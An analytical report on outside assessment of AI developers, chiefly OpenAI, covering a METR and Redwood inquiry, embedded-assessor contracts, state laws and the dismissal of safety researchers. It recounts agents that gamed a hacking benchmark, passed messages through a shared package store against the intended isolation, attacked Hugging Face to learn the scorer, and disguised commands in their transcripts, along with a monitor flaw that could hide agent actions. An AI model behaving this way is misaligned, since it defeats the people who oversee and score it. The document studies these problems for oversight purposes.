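An external assessor can see some unpublished records that the organisations rating developers' policies cannot, and may notice something that a safety leader and an internal board have both missed.

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws and at first thought that no attacker could use them. But when they combined the flaws with a trick that makes an agent obey an attacker, the attack worked about half the time. CAISI's team may have needed its security expertise to find the flaws and its AI expertise to see that an attacker could use them. A single case that OpenAI chose to publicise doesn't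 show how often outsiders find what insiders missed.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs enough access to choose what to examine. If the developer picks the records, the assessor can check whether they support the developer's conclusion, but can't tell what is missing. An assessor who can search the developer's systems can also follow an unexpected lead without asking permission.

The length of access matters for similar reasons. Some outside testers have had no access before a release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. In a few days they can run tests they have already built, but with a month they can design tests for a particular model, find the mistakes in those tests and run them again. Longer access takes up more time for the developer's staff who supervise the testers, and may delay the release.

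Freedom to publish is harder to arrange, since a full report could help rivals or attackers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. But a developer that can remove anything from a report could also hide unfavorable findings. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer remove secret evidence but not the conclusion, and to let the assessor say what difference the missing evidence made.

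An outside assessor's payment shouldn't depend on its findings. A developer could ensure this by paying in advance or through a third party. Assessors who refuse payment altogether are under less pressure, but they still have a reason to be lenient if their work depends on being invited back.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the limits they worked under.

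The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The company first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

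OpenAI gave the outside assessors about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to ask for each dataset because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

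The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

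Some agents also studied how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they matter for oversight because a developer's monitors and reviewers rely on the transcripts.

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in a talk on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside assessors added to this by measuring how many agents had used it and explaining why they joined the attack. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own 37-page report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, so readers would have learned less from it about the agents' reasons.

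The extra visits improved the inquiry. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. To check that the records were reasonably complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

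#### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, or their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The inquiry therefore explains what the agents did, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, which would help most in judging the company's safety leadership.

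OpenAI's own review covered more. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But METR and Redwood didn't see that report before publication, and their job didn't include confirming its claims.

The three investigators also had far too much to read. Covering all 1,196 transcripts in the last two days would have meant reading about 200 a day each, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one). They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the message board, so an outside inquiry was relying on the developer's model to interpret that model's own misconduct. The analysis may still be right, but repeating part of it with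 another company's model would have been a useful check.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 extracts of raw reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one, and commented on structure and tone. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. To their credit, they also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but this worry shows how an unpaid assessor can still depend on the company.

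METR wants developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should require independent investigation above a certain severity. The reader's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents without needing an airline's invitation. An AI investigator with that power would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite it back, though it would still need a way to read the transcripts.

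### From the September pledges to the November contracts

METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement that summer. Each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

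On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October METR said this would ideally mean access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The terms Anthropic has offered its own evaluators are less clear.

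OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
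| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Not established | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not established | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit, gives the clearest account of its contract in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, although OpenAI provides equipment and computing power. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

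The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because it covers models like those that escaped in July and September. But Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to it. This gives the committee a regular source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's managers, which it has lacked. The arrangement will help only if the directors read the report and press for changes, since the public won't know what the directors were told.

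Apollo's contract allows OpenAI to withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also tell the public how these limits affected its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

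Access to staff is weaker. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. An employee with bad news therefore can't confide in Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

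Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, as thezvi argues, because its main task is to help OpenAI find and fix problems. thezvi also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that the firm values its independence, but it is still helping to improve a training run rather than judging it.

By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. One of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Limited records make it hard to establish that they have not. If a model does this in one of every 10,000 tasks, and Apollo reads 5,000 tasks at random, Apollo has about a 61% chance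 of finding no instance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Reading 30,000 would reduce that to about 5%. These figures assume random selection, so they would not apply if OpenAI chose the tasks.

### What laws and agreements require

A developer can end a voluntary pilot at any time. Legal duties last longer, but most have more to do with documents and reports than with the people in charge.

| Measure | Main duty | Date | Enforcement | Qualifications for the safety leader |
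|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for severe risks and provide resources | Published July 2025 | Fines under the AI Act, from August 2026 | None specified |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
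| Illinois SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| California SB 813 | Would let approved private bodies certify developers | Introduced 2025 | Attorney general could withdraw a body's approval | None for developers' leaders |
| California AB 1405 | Would make AI auditors enrol with the state | Introduced 2025 | State agency would keep a register and receive complaints | None for developers' leaders |
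| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside assessment | Signed September 2026 | None | None known |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most relevant to safety roles. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its commitment on allocating responsibility covers four roles: overseeing severe risks, being responsible for managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the arrangements function. These roles resemble the three-lines model with board oversight added.

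An executive who holds the support and monitoring role must not also be responsible for core business such as research or product development. Glaese therefore couldn't hold that role at OpenAI, and Kaplan probably couldn't at Anthropic. Both companies have signed the code, but neither is necessarily breaking it, because they can give the role to somebody else. Assessing their compliance requires knowing who holds it.

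Under the code, companies should also provide enough staff, money, computing power and information for the work. The people who evaluate models should have relevant expertise, but the code doesn't require the executive above them to have a particular career background. The European Commission can enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

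California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and use of outside assessors. A company could apparently comply by honestly describing a weak arrangement. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

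An incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false transcripts that METR and Redwood found might count, since ExploitGym was meant to test hacking, not deception. But people could disagree about whether small experiments materially increased the risk. Outside evidence can therefore affect what a company has to report, as well as what the public learns.

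Amendments that the governor negotiated in late 2025 made New York's RAISE Act resemble SB 53. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office might eventually build the expertise to question a developer's safety leader, though the act doesn't let it veto releases.

The two California bills deal with the assessors themselves. SB 813, in its original form, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body certified them. This could reward good practice, but developers might also look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and their later progress is uncertain. The final requirements of Illinois SB 315 are also uncertain,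 so the bill can't yet support any claim about developers' duties.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, but it may have had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced the four assessors. thezvi pointed out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

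### Three dismissals in October

Shortly before OpenAI signed these contracts, it dismissed three of the employees who knew its outside assessors best. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had helped organise a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

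OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. Its first statement said the three people it dismissed had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". After they published their letter on 8 October, the company said it had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

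Korbak, one of the fired researchers, said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when, and that he got nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

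Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruitment. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, she said she had asked the IT department to end the access, then accidentally opened a confidential message on her phone and told the executive soon afterwards.

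The fired safety researchers sent their open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In it, they denied leaking a story about new models that are harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated their dealings with outsiders with directors and senior executives. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported. OpenAI replied that it was already finalising contracts with assessors, and signed them five weeks later.

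Both accounts could be partly true, and there isn't enough public evidence to decide between them. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets even if that person has also raised awkward concerns, and it may withhold details to protect other people's privacy. But OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't check the claim. The researchers have given more detail, but they are defending their reputations and may not know everything the investigation found.

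Regardless of who is right, other employees may avoid conversations that OpenAI would allow if they can't tell what the three did wrong. An engineer who notices that METR is missing an important set of transcripts might previously have called Korbak but may now keep quiet, and METR would have no way of knowing.

Internal review has the same weakness. A worrying result usually passes through several people before it reaches a board. If there are four people and each passes it on 90% of the time, the board hears about it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If fear reduces each person's rate to 80%, the board hears about it only 41% of the time. This can happen without anyone lying, and a director's excellent judgement would not make the result more likely to reach the board.

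In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Two months later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. The November contracts give OpenAI a formal process for staff to speak to assessors, which should make the rules clearer, but the process isn't anonymous.

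### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 contains the most relevant American protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably included all three researchers. A developer may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

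METR isn't on that list, so the act probably doesn't protect what Korbak told its investigators. His internal warnings might be protected, but only if he had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough. If he could show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

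Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to their officers and directors. That may be too slow for a release two weeks away, but it prevents a safety leader from quietly settling a report without the directors hearing about it.

California's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of workers and protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager. It is less useful when a serious risk breaks no law. New York's labour law also protects some reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities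 about severe risks. A researcher employed in San Francisco may get little help from either the directive or the code.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside assessor, although the 2024 letter asked for very similar protection. Legislators could add approved assessors to SB 53's list of recipients, with limits on the trade secrets that staff may share. They would then have to decide which organisations qualify, and a public register like the one in AB 1405 would be a sensible starting point.
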